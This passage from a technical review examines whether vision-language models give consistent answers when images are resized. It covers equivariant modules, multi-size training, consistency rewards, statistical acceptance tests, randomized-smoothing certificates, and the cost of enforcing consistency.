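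Their module stretches some parts of the picture and squeezes others. Along one axis, for example, it could map the left half onto the first 60 percent of the width and the right half onto the remaining 40 percent, which stretches the left half to 1.2 times its original width and squeezes the right half to 0.8 times. The map never folds back on itself, so the network can always reverse it. A small network finds the right map by improving its estimate repeatedly until the estimate stops changing, which is the "equilibrium" in the name.

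Rahman and colleagues apply the module to the features inside an existing classifier. Correcting the input image directly lowered the average accuracy of one classifier, Swin, from 77.9 to 74.7 percent.

The module was tested on ImageNet photos in which the main object had been cut out, the hole filled, and the object pasted back at 0.7 to 1.3 times its original size. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on rescaled objects, the module raised the accuracy of four classifiers by only 0.2 to 0.4 points. Their invariance error, which measures how much the output changes with object size, fell by at most about 1 percent of its value. Swin had been 4.9 points less accurate on objects shrunk to 0.7 times their original size than on objects at their original size, and the module narrowed this gap to 4.6 points. The gains were much larger on handwritten digits, where the module more than halved Swin's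 invariance error.

For resampling, a canonicalizer could resize every image to a fixed size. LLaVA-1.5 already does this, and its answers still vary between copies of the same image at different sizes.

### Do steadier features help?

All these designs assume that keeping a network's features stable will keep its answers stable. *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance* (Kirupakaran, September 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Kirupakaran shrank the input images of 20 ImageNet classifiers from seven families and found the smallest relative size at which each classifier kept a set fraction of its full-size accuracy.

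More accurate classifiers tolerated more shrinking. The fitted line is

smallest size = 1.639 − 1.282 × accuracy,

so a classifier with 70 percent accuracy needs about 74 percent of the original size, and one with 80 percent accuracy needs about 61 percent. Accuracy explained 79 percent of the variation between classifiers. The number of parameters added almost nothing to this, and the family a classifier belonged to added no statistically significant amount.

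Feature stability had no measurable correlation with tolerance to shrinking (−0.003). With only 20 classifiers, the 95 percent interval runs from −0.53 to 0.48, so this isn't strong evidence that the two are unrelated. A single stability score could also miss changes in the few features that matter.

Better models won't necessarily become consistent by themselves. The more accurate classifiers may also have been better trained, and the classifier study can't separate the two effects. It also measured retained accuracy, which doesn't show whether the same images kept their labels. Among the vision-language models in Schild and de Melo's test, the most accurate was the worst at keeping its answers when images were enlarged.

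### Training on many sizes

Developers can also train a model on copies of images at different sizes without changing its design. Li and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a complete vision-language model, and specifically targeted resampling. They took 628 images with questions about spatial relations and resized each image to all 12 Res-Bench sizes, which gave 7,536 training examples. They updated all the model's parameters over ten passes through the data. None of the training images appear in Res-Bench.

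Accuracy on instance reasoning, the ability closest to the training task, rose from 45.4 to 60.7 percent. Li and colleagues also report that the relative continuous error (RCE) on that task fell from 0.539 to 0.478, and conclude that the model became more stable. But RCE is the total change in accuracy between sizes (ACE) divided by average accuracy, so it can fall just because accuracy rises. Multiplying the two back together gives these results:

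| Ability | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ACE before | ACE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance reasoning | 0.454 | 0.607 | 0.245 | 0.290 |
| Coarse perception | 0.678 | 0.670 | 0.250 | 0.290 |
| Fine-grained perception | 0.510 | 0.495 | 0.295 | 0.270 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.469 | 0.445 | 0.145 | 0.125 |
| Mathematics | 0.266 | 0.295 | 0.175 | 0.170 |
| Reading text | 0.540 | 0.540 | 0.664 | 0.692 |

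On the trained task, accuracy varied more across sizes after training than before. Some of that variation may be improvement from extra detail, which ACE also counts as error. Over the whole benchmark, ACE fell only from 0.224 to 0.220, while average accuracy rose from 48.6 to 50.8 percent. ACE fell for three of the untrained abilities and rose for two, so the evidence that stability transferred to other tasks is weak.

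The experiment also lacks a comparison model trained on the same images at a single size. Without one, we can't tell how much of the 15-point gain came from mixing sizes and how much from training on spatial questions.

Training on small copies may also teach the model to guess when it can't see enough, if the examples pair a 112-pixel copy with the full answer. That probably matters little for the position of a large object, but with a receipt, the model would be learning to make up text it can't read.

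### Rewarding agreement between copies

Li and colleagues train on every copy of an image as a separate example, without comparing the model's answers for two copies of the same image. Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) add this comparison with ConsistRoll, a method described in *Consistency as Inductive Bias*. They tested it on complete vision-language models, but with rotated images rather than resized ones.

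ConsistRoll modifies a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates a group of answers and learns from those that score above the group's average. Half of the answers now come from the original image and half from the rotated copy. Each correct answer earns 1 point, and a pair earns a bonus of λ if both answers are correct and agree. If p₀ and p₁ are the chances of a correct answer for the two views, the expected reward is

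½(p₀ + p₁) + λp₀p₁.

When λ = 1, for example, a model that is always right about the original and always wrong about the rotated copy earns 0.5. A model that is right half the time on each earns 0.75, although its average accuracy is the same. Giving the same wrong answer for both images earns 0.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 52.8 percent on a set of mathematics and logic tests, up from 50.6 percent under the standard method. Qwen3-VL-4B rose from 57.1 to 58.6 percent, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose only from 43.1 to 43.5 percent.

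The method should carry over to resized copies if the pairs are chosen carefully. Zou and colleagues use the bonus only where they know the rotation leaves the answer unchanged. For resizing, that means leaving out copies that have lost the necessary detail, or rewarding "I can't tell" for them. Rewarding a model for reading "50" from digits 2 pixels tall would encourage guessing.

### What a perfect encoder would leave unsolved

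Only two of the methods above, ConsistRoll and Li and colleagues' fine-tuning, were tested in complete vision-language models, and of those two only the fine-tuning used resized images. The redesigned networks classified pictures or labelled their parts, and none passed its features to a language model.

Even an encoder that extracted everything that survives a resize, and represented it equally well at any size, couldn't recover lost detail, so certified pairs would remain indistinguishable. It would also correctly read a masked message from every copy in which the message was legible, even when the user can't see it.

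Even with an equivariant encoder, the language model's answers could still vary with image size. In a native-resolution model, copies of an image at different sizes would still produce different numbers of tokens, so the language model would have to give the same answer from 576 tokens as from 2,304. Resizing an image across a configuration boundary could still change how the model tiles it, and the model could still fail to use text it can read.

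Experiments that change an image's position or rotation also point to problems after the encoder. *Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) placed a picture in each cell of a three-by-three grid and compared the visual features with the picture's caption. For all five models, the match was about equally good in every position, which suggests that their position bias arises after the encoder. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) found that encoders produce similar features when an image turns by up to 30 degrees, yet complete models often fail to recognise a rotated character as the same one.

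Neither paper tested resizing. Features can also be similar without being identical, so a measure that summarises a whole image could stay almost the same while one digit on a receipt became unreadable. Still, if the later stages cause much of the inconsistency, training with a reward for the final answer has an advantage over a new encoder, because it can change every part of the model that helps to produce that answer.

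## How can one test or prove that a model meets the requirement?

A buyer can check a vision-language model for scale consistency with an acceptance test, a fixed procedure whose pass mark the buyer and supplier agree on in advance. Suppose a company wants a model that reads shop names, dates and totals from photographed receipts. Before running the model, the company has to decide which resized copies of each photo to include, which questions can still be answered at each size, and which differences between the model's answers count as failures.

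### Setting up the test

The company first writes down its resampling set. The set might list five widths between 500 and 2,000 pixels, two resizing methods, each with its library, version and anti-aliasing setting, and the two successive resizes that the company's own app performs. It should also include pairs of copies that differ in size by one pixel and fall on either side of a configuration boundary. The model version, prompt and sampling settings must stay fixed, because changing any of them can change an answer.

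People then label which questions they can still answer at each size. They should start with the smallest copy, because someone who has already read £18.40 on the full-size photo will probably make it out in a blurry copy too. If nearly everyone reads the total correctly, the model should be able to read it too. If people disagree, the company can leave that copy out when it counts needless abstentions.

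To allow for a model's ordinary variation, which reached 16 percent of repeated readings in Vohra and Xu's tests, the company should send some unchanged images several times and calculate

excess = disagreement between resampled copies − disagreement between identical copies.

If a model gives its usual answer 90 percent of the time and one other answer otherwise, its answers to two identical requests will differ in 18 percent of cases (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Taking the majority of five answers for each copy of the image cuts this to 1.7 percent, which makes the effect of resizing much easier to detect. Users normally get only one answer, though, so the company also needs the single-answer results.

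The next step is to compare the answers. If the correct total is £18.40, these are the main possibilities:

| Full-size photo | Smaller copy | Can people read the total in the smaller copy? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| £18.40 | £18.40 | Yes | Pass |
| £18.40 | £13.40 | Yes or no | Contradiction |
| £18.40 | "I can't tell" | No | Pass |
| £18.40 | "I can't tell" | Yes | Needless abstention |
| £18.40 | £18.40 | No | Agreement, but possibly a guess |
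| "I can't tell" | £18.40 | Yes or no | Detail that the full-size answer lacked |

The test should count contradictions and abstentions separately, because a model can reduce one by increasing the other. It also needs questions whose answers have definitely disappeared from the image, since models often fail to notice that something is missing. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) used photographs edited to remove an essential part. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly for 97.1 percent of the originals but reported the part as not visible for only 29.4 percent of the edited images. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state distinguished edited images from originals better than the model's answers did, so the model had information that it didn't use.

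Ordinary receipts almost never contain hidden messages, so the company has to add test images designed to look different at different scales. Aliasing and masked images test whether the model reports text that people can't see at full size. Cakiroglu and colleagues construct certified pairs of images that become identical when resized. These pairs test whether the model says it can't tell.

### Why one consistency score can mislead

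*Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons not to rely on accuracy or consistency over a fixed set of images. Accuracy rises when a change to an image happens to correct a wrong answer, even though the changed answer shows that the model is unstable. Consistency can look high because the chosen changes barely affect that model.

Their own tests used slight changes in exposure rather than resizing. On a set of multi-step reasoning questions, these changes flipped 9.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers and 21.7 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's, although both models got more than 91 percent of the original questions right.

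Jung and colleagues sort altered images into those that flip a given model's answer and those that don't, then test any repair on both groups. This shows whether a repair disturbs stable answers as well as restoring flipped ones. Their own repair adjusts the model's internal state while it generates an answer. For Qwen3-VL-8B under exposure changes, it restored 64.5 percent of the flipped answers but kept only 87.9 percent of the stable ones. If 10 percent of answers flipped in ordinary use, the repair would restore about 6 answers in every 100 and disturb about 11.

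The company can't use these groups to estimate how often answers flip in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for changes that would flip an answer, using an average of about 13 model calls per search. A random sample is better for estimating that rate.

### How many images are enough?

Suppose a model fails on a share p of all images. The chance that n randomly chosen images produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one for which this chance is 5 percent:

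p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Zhao, Ji and colleagues first tested ScaleGuard on 70 clean images and had no false alarms, which gives a bound of 4.2 percent. Their second test had no false alarms on 40 clean images, which gives a bound of 7.2 percent.

To show with 95 percent confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1 percent, a test needs 299 randomly chosen images without a failure. A model that fails on 1 percent of images would pass n of them in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 0.05 at n = 299. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes 2,995 images without a failure.

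A test that allows no failures will often reject a good model. Allowing a few failures in a larger sample gives the same protection to the buyer and is fairer to the supplier:

| Failures allowed | Images needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |

The company has to choose a row before the test starts. If it adds images after each failure until the numbers look acceptable, the 95 percent confidence no longer holds.

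The calculation also requires independent images. Twelve resized copies of each of 25 receipts give 300 comparisons, but a receipt that confuses the model at one size will probably confuse it at others. In the worst case, the company has only 25 independent results, and the bound is 11.3 percent even if no comparison fails.

Many models can't realistically pass a test that allows no disagreements, because their answers vary randomly. If identical requests disagree 3 percent of the time, the chance of 299 comparisons without a disagreement is about 1 in 10,000. The company then has to set a limit on how much more often resampled pairs disagree than identical pairs, which requires more images. For example, if 5 percent of 1,000 resampled pairs disagree and 3 percent of 1,000 identical pairs do, the difference is 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

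These bounds apply only to images like those in the sample. Results from the company's customers' receipts can't support a claim about screenshots, and they may no longer hold after the supplier updates the model. If the company wants the same 1 percent limit for five kinds of image, with 95 percent confidence that all five claims are true, it must test 459 images of each kind without a failure.

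The images built to change with scale need a separate score, which applies only to the methods of attack that the testers used.

### When agreement hides an error

A model can give the same answer for every rescaled copy of an image and be wrong each time. In *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (August 2026), Khanbayov and Kurban worked out exactly which errors this kind of test misses.

They treat a model as a function e that turns the correct answer a into a reported answer e(a). Suppose someone edits the data behind a chart, so that the correct answer changes from a to φ(a). The model reports e(φ(a)) for the edited chart. A tester who knows only the first report and the edit expects φ(e(a)). The test therefore misses the error exactly when

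e(φ(a)) = φ(e(a)),

which means that e and φ commute, or give the same result in either order.

Resampling doesn't change the correct answer, so φ(a) = a and both sides equal e(a), whatever the error is. Testing with more sizes or resampling kernels can't expose an error that is the same in every copy.

A model that doubles every value is a simple example. Suppose a bar has a height of 30:

| Change to the chart | Correct answer | Model's answer | Answer expected from the first report | Result |
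|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 60 | | |
| Resized | 30 | 60 | 60 | Passes |
| Every value tripled | 90 | 180 | 180 | Passes |
| 10 added to every value | 40 | 80 | 70 | Caught |

A model that adds 7 to every value has the opposite weakness. It reads 30 as 37 and 40 as 47, so it passes when the tester adds 10. But when the tester triples 30 to 90, the model reads 97 instead of the expected 111, which is three times 37.

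Khanbayov and Kurban prove that these two edits together detect every error of the form e(a) = αa + β. Multiplying the data by c gives a mismatch of β(1 − c), which is zero only if β = 0. Adding δ gives a mismatch of δ(α − 1), which is zero only if α = 1. A model that passes both tests must have α = 1 and β = 0, so it reads the chart correctly.

The tester has to scale and shift the values in separate edits, because a combined edit can miss an error. Suppose a single edit doubles every value and adds 10, and the model misreads every value in the same way, so it reads 30 as 70. The edit changes 30 to 70, which the model reads as 150. The tester also expects 2 × 70 + 10 = 150, so the model passes. Doubling alone would have caught the error, because the model would read 60 as 130 when the tester expected 140.

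Consistently confused labels are harder to catch. A model that always mistakes bars A and B for each other passes a test that swaps them. With six labels, there are 719 wrong ways to match reported labels to correct ones. Swapping two labels fails to expose 47 of them, while moving every label one place along, with the last going to the front, fails to expose only 5.

### Does the theory work on real models?

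Khanbayov and Kurban tested three open models on charts they drew from known data. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they found 97 wrong answers that stayed mostly the same when they redrew the chart in other styles. A consistency test would miss these errors.

| Edit | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| Multiply the values | 57 of 64 |
| Add to the values | 48 of 64 |
| Remove the largest value | 4 of 24 |
| Swap two labels | 2 of 31 |
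| Change the axis range, leaving the answer the same | 13 of 97 |

The pattern fits the theory well. A score based on all the edits flagged 53.6 percent of the 97 errors, but also flagged 14 percent of correct answers. At the same false-alarm rate, using the probabilities the model assigned to its own words flagged 25.8 percent of the errors. None of the edits produced a mismatch for 28 of the errors.

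Some of the errors the test catches may not be systematic. If a model misreads the original chart but reads the edited one correctly, the answers don't match and the test flags it. This probably happened at times, because models were 3.8 to 8.4 points more accurate on charts with an added amount than on the originals.

The researchers also classified 200 wrong answers by hand, 151 as errors of the form αa + β and 49 as confused labels. The test detected 92.1 percent of the αa + β errors and 29.8 percent of the confused labels. The classification is weaker evidence than it seems, because any single wrong number fits some choice of α and β. A model that reads 30 as 41 could be adding 11, multiplying by about 1.37, or guessing.

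In a separate test on 150 charts with six labels, moving every label along flagged 44.0 percent of the charts, while swapping two labels flagged 5.3 percent. Khanbayov and Kurban say this eightfold gain matches the theory, in which 48 of the 720 possible error patterns go undetected after a swap and 6 after moving every label. The match is probably a coincidence, because if all 720 patterns were equally likely, the swap would catch about 93 percent of them and moving every label about 99 percent.

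The method's main limitation is that the tester needs the data behind the picture. In a pilot with published charts, another model recovered the data for 218 of 230, and the researchers redrew each chart with every value doubled. GPT-4o's answers failed to double in 47.5 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 22.0 percent. Ordinary photographs are harder to edit this way. But the receipt company could generate receipts from a spreadsheet, add £10 to the totals in one version and double them in another, and test both versions at every size. It still needs people to provide the correct answers for real photographs.

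### Writing the requirement as a formula

Testing covers a sample of images, while a proof could cover every image in a defined set. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes a language for stating the property to be proved. Its formulas combine sums, comparisons, "and", "or", "not" and "for all" with statements of the form N(x) = y, which means that network N produces output y from input x.

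Scale consistency for an image classifier fits into this language. Let K₁ and K₂ be two ways of resizing a large image x to the classifier's input size, and let D be a set of images. The formula is

for all x in D: if N(K₁x) = y and N(K₂x) = y′, then the highest score in y and the highest score in y′ belong to the same label.

Resizing with a fixed kernel is allowed because each output pixel is a weighted sum of input pixels.

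Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide whether any such formula is true for a network built from weighted sums and ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. The algorithm splits each unit into two cases, negative input and positive input. A hundred units can give 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest for large networks. It also doesn't cover ordinary transformer attention, which multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and then takes exponentials.

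Choosing D is just as difficult. If D contains every possible grid of pixels, the formula will almost certainly be false, because some strange pattern will give different labels. If D should contain only photographs of receipts, someone has to define a receipt in terms of pixel values. Bollig notes that anyone who could write such a definition for dogs and cats would probably not need a neural network. Researchers therefore usually try to prove something about the images close to one known image at a time.

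### Randomized smoothing

The most practical way to do this for large classifiers is randomized smoothing, which requires no knowledge of the network's internal structure. The original version adds random noise to an image many times, runs the classifier on every noisy copy, and returns the most common label. A small change to the image changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change a clear majority.

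If the top label has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, no change smaller than

r = ½σ [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can change the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. Software can only estimate the two probabilities, so it uses a cautious lower limit for p_A and an upper limit for p_B.

*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) applies the noise to the amount of transformation instead of the pixels. To protect against rotation, for example, the method rotates the image by many random angles and uses the model's most common prediction. This works if two transformations in a row add up, as rotating by 10 degrees and then by 20 should equal rotating by 30.

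Successive resizing factors multiply, so their logarithms add. Suppose software resizes an image by random factors with a standard deviation σ of half a doubling, and 90 percent of the copies get one label while 10 percent get another. The formula gives r = 0.64 doublings, so the majority label would stay the same for any resize between 64 and 156 percent of the original size.

In *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, Muravev and Petiushko (2021) replaced the bell curve with a lopsided distribution. With the same 90 and 10 percent, it covers resizing factors from 0.39 to 1.82. They argue that lopsided distributions may suit resizing because shrinking does more damage than enlarging.

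### Bounding the interpolation error

Both guarantees assume that transformations combine exactly, but in practice they don't. Rotating an image twice by 15 degrees gives different pixels from rotating it once by 30 degrees, because the software interpolates and rounds pixel values each time. Repeated resizing has the same problem with most resampling kernels.

Fischer and colleagues deal with this in two layers. They first measure E, the largest pixel difference between rotating an image in two steps and rotating it in one, and use ordinary pixel noise to make the classifier robust to any change smaller than E. The second layer is a vote of this classifier over random rotations. If the difference can exceed E with probability ρ, they subtract ρ from p_A and add it to p_B.

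This takes a lot of computing. Each image from Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in ten classes, required about 125,000 runs of the classifier, with 2,500 noisy copies for each of 50 random rotations. The smoothed classifier was correct and certified for rotations up to 30 degrees on 50 percent of the photographs, using an error limit that held for about 99 percent of images. For these large images the team estimated E from ten random rotations, so the guarantee formally covers only random rotations, not the worst one.

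Fischer and colleagues also offer a stronger guarantee for an image that someone has already transformed. Their software computes the range of originals that could have produced it and an error limit that holds for all of them. For a heavily shrunken image, that range may include pictures with different correct answers, in which case no certificate could cover them all.

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, don't need transformations to combine. To cover every scaling factor from 0.7 to 1.3, they choose a series of factors and scale the image by each. Around each scaled image, they find the pixel distance R within which the label can't change. They then calculate M, the largest distance from any image in the range to the nearest of these scaled images. If M is smaller than R, these distances cover the whole range, so the label can't change anywhere in it.

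Calculating M requires a second, finer series of factors between the first ones. The software measures the pixel differences at these factors and adds an allowance for how quickly they could grow in the remaining gaps. The finer series doesn't require running the classifier, which saves most of the computation.

The table shows the TSS results for scaling by up to 30 percent in either direction, on 500 images from each dataset. The certified figure is the share of images that the classifier labelled correctly with a guarantee.

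| Dataset | Certified accuracy | TSS accuracy under attack | Ordinary classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 97.2% | 99.2% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 58.8% | 67.0% | 51.2% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

On ImageNet, the ordinary classifier withstood the attacks better than the certified one, so the guarantee came at a high price in accuracy.

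These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they don't measure scale consistency. Muravev and Petiushko point out that TSS scales the picture inside a fixed frame and fills any empty space with black, which changes the size of objects relative to the frame.

Muravev and Petiushko tested something closer to resampling by shrinking images and enlarging them back to their original size. They found that the interpolation error was too large for smoothing to handle with acceptable accuracy. High-resolution photographs had the same problem.

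If noise of σ = 0.5 is added to pixel values between 0 and 1, and 99 percent of the noisy copies get the same label, the safe distance is about 1.16. An ImageNet picture with 224 × 224 pixels and three colours has 150,528 values. If every value changes by the same amount, each can safely change by at most 1.16 / √150,528, or about 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 brightness levels.

### Checking every copy instead

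For a declared resampling set, a tester can run the model on every resized copy of an image, which is a simpler method and can give a stronger result. Li and colleagues reject trying every possible transformation because quantities such as rotation angles vary continuously, but image widths are whole numbers. If the proportions stay fixed, the 1,501 widths from 500 to 2,000 pixels and two resizing methods give 3,002 copies. Testing them all takes fewer runs than most smoothing certificates.

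If the model is deterministic, checking every resize determines without statistical error whether it meets the requirement. This works for any such model and any rule for comparing answers. It quickly becomes impractical for chains of resizes, since two in a row give about 9 million combinations. The result applies to one image at a time, as with the smoothing certificates.

### From labels to sentences

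A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a vision-language model writes text. If every possible text counts as a separate label, votes for "£18.40" and "The total is £18.40" are counted separately, even though both give the same total. A model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has more than 10¹⁰³ possible answers of 20 tokens.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, use a second language model as a judge to group answers that mean the same thing. The largest group determines the final answer. In simpler cases, the judge only classifies each answer as harmful or not, or by which of a robot's permitted actions it describes.

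The judge makes mistakes, so the researchers correct for them. If the judge puts an answer in the wrong one of two groups with probability ε, and a share q of the answers appears to belong to the winning group, the true share is

p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

For q = 0.90 and ε = 0.05, this gives 0.94. If q is above one half and ε is below one half, using q is provably safe, even when ε is unknown.

The proof assumes that the judge makes both kinds of mistake equally often, which may not be true. Suppose 60 percent of the answers are "£18.40" and the rest are "£13.40". If the judge wrongly accepts 30 percent of the second group as matching the first and never makes the opposite mistake, q is 0.72 when the true share is 0.60. The certificate would then be stronger than the true share justifies.

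Computing time is another obstacle. According to earlier analysis, each image needed 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies. If each answer takes two seconds, 100,000 answers take more than 55 hours. Seferis and colleagues show that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies can be enough with little loss, which makes occasional checks practical.

Their guarantee covers pixel noise, not resizing. It also applies to the majority answer over many noisy copies, so a user who asks the model once doesn't get the same protection. The later *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) deals with mixtures of different kinds of change, but there still seems to be no certificate for resampling in a complete vision-language model.

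Even an accurate judge that takes little compute wouldn't be enough for the road-sign rule, which lets an answer become vaguer as detail disappears. Smoothing needs groups of equivalent answers, and compatible answers don't form such groups. For example, "a speed limit" is compatible with both "50" and "80", but "50" and "80" aren't compatible with each other. If the judge groups compatible answers, the result can depend on which answer it receives first. If it groups only answers with the same meaning, a change from "50" to "I can't tell" counts as a failure even when the digits are illegible.

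## What does enforcing consistency cost?

A company pays for an acceptance test once per model version, but making a model consistent can add to the cost of processing every image, because the model may use more visual tokens or need more calls. The model may also refuse more questions. Some of the least expensive ways to make answers agree also make the answers worse.

### Giving both copies the same configuration

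Answers flip more often when resizing moves an image into a different visual configuration, so an obvious fix is to process both copies of the image with the same configuration. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* measured the effects of this fix on pairs of copies that fall on opposite sides of a configuration boundary. "Low" means both copies get the configuration with fewer tokens or tiles, and "high" means both get the one with more. The changes are relative to letting the software choose each copy's configuration.

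| Model | Shared configuration | Flip rate (points) | Accuracy (points) | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Low | −3.32 | −0.34 | −3.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | High | −4.05 | −0.02 | +3.4% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | Low | −4.83 | −2.66 | −37.6% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | High | −7.03 | +3.03 | +37.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Low | −6.49 | −2.37 | −24.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | High | −6.74 | +2.00 | +24.0% |
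| InternVL3-8B | Low | −9.03 | −0.43 | −44.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | High | −7.38 | +0.70 | +44.2% |

Both configurations made all four models more consistent. The high configuration also raised accuracy in three of them, but it used more tokens. Qwen3-VL lost accuracy under both configurations, though its loss under the high one amounted to one answer in 5,000.

The table understates the drawbacks of enforcing consistency across all sizes. Its pairs differ by a single row or column of pixels, and the researchers knew which two copies to match. A real service receives one image without information about other copies, so it would have to use the same configuration for every size. Always using InternVL's nine-tile grid for square pictures would multiply the tokens for the smallest ones by ten, and always using a single tile would make many documents illegible.

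### Reading an image ten times

ScaleGuard, the detector that looks for text present only in smaller copies, reads one 512-pixel view and nine smaller ones: three each at 256, 128 and 64 pixels. At one token per 28 × 28 pixels, counting partial patches as whole ones, the views need 19 × 19 = 361, 10 × 10 = 100, 5 × 5 = 25 and 3 × 3 = 9 tokens. The total is

361 + 3 × (100 + 25 + 9) = 763,

or about 2.1 times the tokens for the large view alone. If the software enlarges the small copies back to 512 pixels first, as Zhao, Ji and colleagues did when they measured attack success in their defence experiment, the total is 3,610.

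The number of model calls may matter more, because every call repeats the instructions and produces a transcript. Suppose the instructions take 200 tokens and each transcript takes 150. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) lists prices for OpenAI's o3 model of $2 per million tokens read and $8 per million written. At those prices, a single reading costs 0.23 cents and ten readings cost about 1.75 cents, of which the image tokens account for only 0.15 cents. Ten readings use roughly twice as many image tokens as one but cost 7.5 times as much, not counting the cost of answering the user's question.

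The delay depends on the hardware. According to *Exstill* (2026), a small model takes about two milliseconds per token on a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models) serving one conversation. Ten transcripts would take about 3 seconds one after another, or 0.3 seconds in parallel on separate chips. Running them together on one chip slows each one down. Zhao, Ji and colleagues don't report how long ScaleGuard takes.

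Extra views can improve accuracy as well as consistency. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, drew each chart in eight styles and took the most common answer, or the median for numerical answers. This raised the accuracy of three open models by 5.5 to 6.1 points. Asking eight times about the same drawing changed accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.3 points. The benefit may not extend to resizing. The styles also varied in resolution, but only the plotting library, bar labels and bar orientation measurably affected answers.

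### Agreement is cheapest when the model sees less

A provider can make a model's answers more consistent across image sizes by shrinking every image to a tiny size before the model processes it. All copies of a picture then become nearly identical inputs, and each uses very few tokens. The table uses the Res-Bench results to estimate the effect of doing this. It covers all 14,400 image-question pairs and assumes that shrinking every copy to 112 pixels gives the accuracy that Li and colleagues measured at that size. ACE is their measure of how much accuracy changes from one size to the next.

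| Model | Correct answers, copies as supplied | Correct answers, all shrunk to 112 pixels | ACE, as supplied | ACE, all shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7,900 | 5,200 | 0.299 | About 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8,100 | 6,000 | 0.201 | About 0 |
| GPT-4o | 7,600 | 6,100 | 0.157 | About 0 |

With smaller images, Qwen2.5-VL would lose a third of its correct answers but get a nearly perfect stability score. Shrinking the images further makes the results worse. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 8.68 percent on one measure at 64 × 64 pixels.

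This kind of failure is called excessive invariance, which means ignoring changes that should alter the answer. Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated it with a network that can run backwards, turning its internal values into an image. They took the values that determine the class from one picture and combined them with all the other values from a second. Each resulting image looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. They blame the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using the rest.

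Training a classifier to ignore small changes can make it more likely to miss changes that alter what people see (Jacobsen, 2019, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*). Tramèr and colleagues altered a few pixels in images of handwritten digits so that people saw a different digit. An ordinary classifier agreed with people 80 percent of the time, while five classifiers built to resist small changes agreed only 27 to 58 percent of the time. The larger the changes a classifier had learned to ignore, the more often it missed that the digit had changed.

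Tramèr and colleagues also found that training robust classifiers on digits that were slightly rotated and shifted, which doesn't change what digit is shown, made them agree with people more often, though still less often than the ordinary classifier did. This supports requiring identical answers only across copies of an image that keep the detail needed to answer.

Khanbayov and Kurban found a similar problem in a complete vision-language model in August 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give its own majority answer across eight drawings of each chart, without providing the correct answers. In all five training runs, the model's answers became more consistent on chart types left out of training, but its accuracy on single drawings of those types fell by 8.4 to 18.8 points.

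Suppose a model reads a chart correctly 40 percent of the time. If its mistakes are spread evenly over three wrong answers, each gets 20 percent and the most common answer is right. If it always makes the same mistake, the wrong answer gets 60 percent, and training on the most common answer pushes that share towards 100 percent. The effect of training therefore depends on how often the most common answer was right to begin with. Khanbayov and Kurban tested only one model and one training setup, and they note that Kaya and colleagues reported gains on nine benchmarks from similar training on natural images.

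Even without such training, a model can be highly consistent and still make many errors. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) asked models pairs of opposite questions about visual illusions. GPT-5's answers were consistent for 92 percent of the pairs, but both were correct for only 61 percent.

### Does higher accuracy come with less stability?

Li and colleagues conclude from Res-Bench that there is a "clear and critical trade-off between peak performance and robustness". Their eight models give no evidence of one, though eight are too few to rule it out. The correlation between a model's best accuracy at any size and its ACE is 0.76, which seems to support a trade-off, but ACE also increases when accuracy improves. After subtracting each model's net rise in accuracy from its ACE, the correlation is −0.10, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.75 to 0.65.

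Only Qwen2.5-VL fits the claim well, with the highest peak (60.9 percent) and the largest reversals. Gemini 1.5 Pro peaked at 60.3 percent with reversals less than half as large. MiniCPM-o reached 58.5 percent with no reversals, using tiling, which Li and colleagues associate with lower peaks.

Schild and de Melo's results and Kirupakaran's suggest opposite answers to this question. The shared-configuration results suggest that a provider willing to use more tokens can often get both accuracy and stability.

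### Refusals and false alarms

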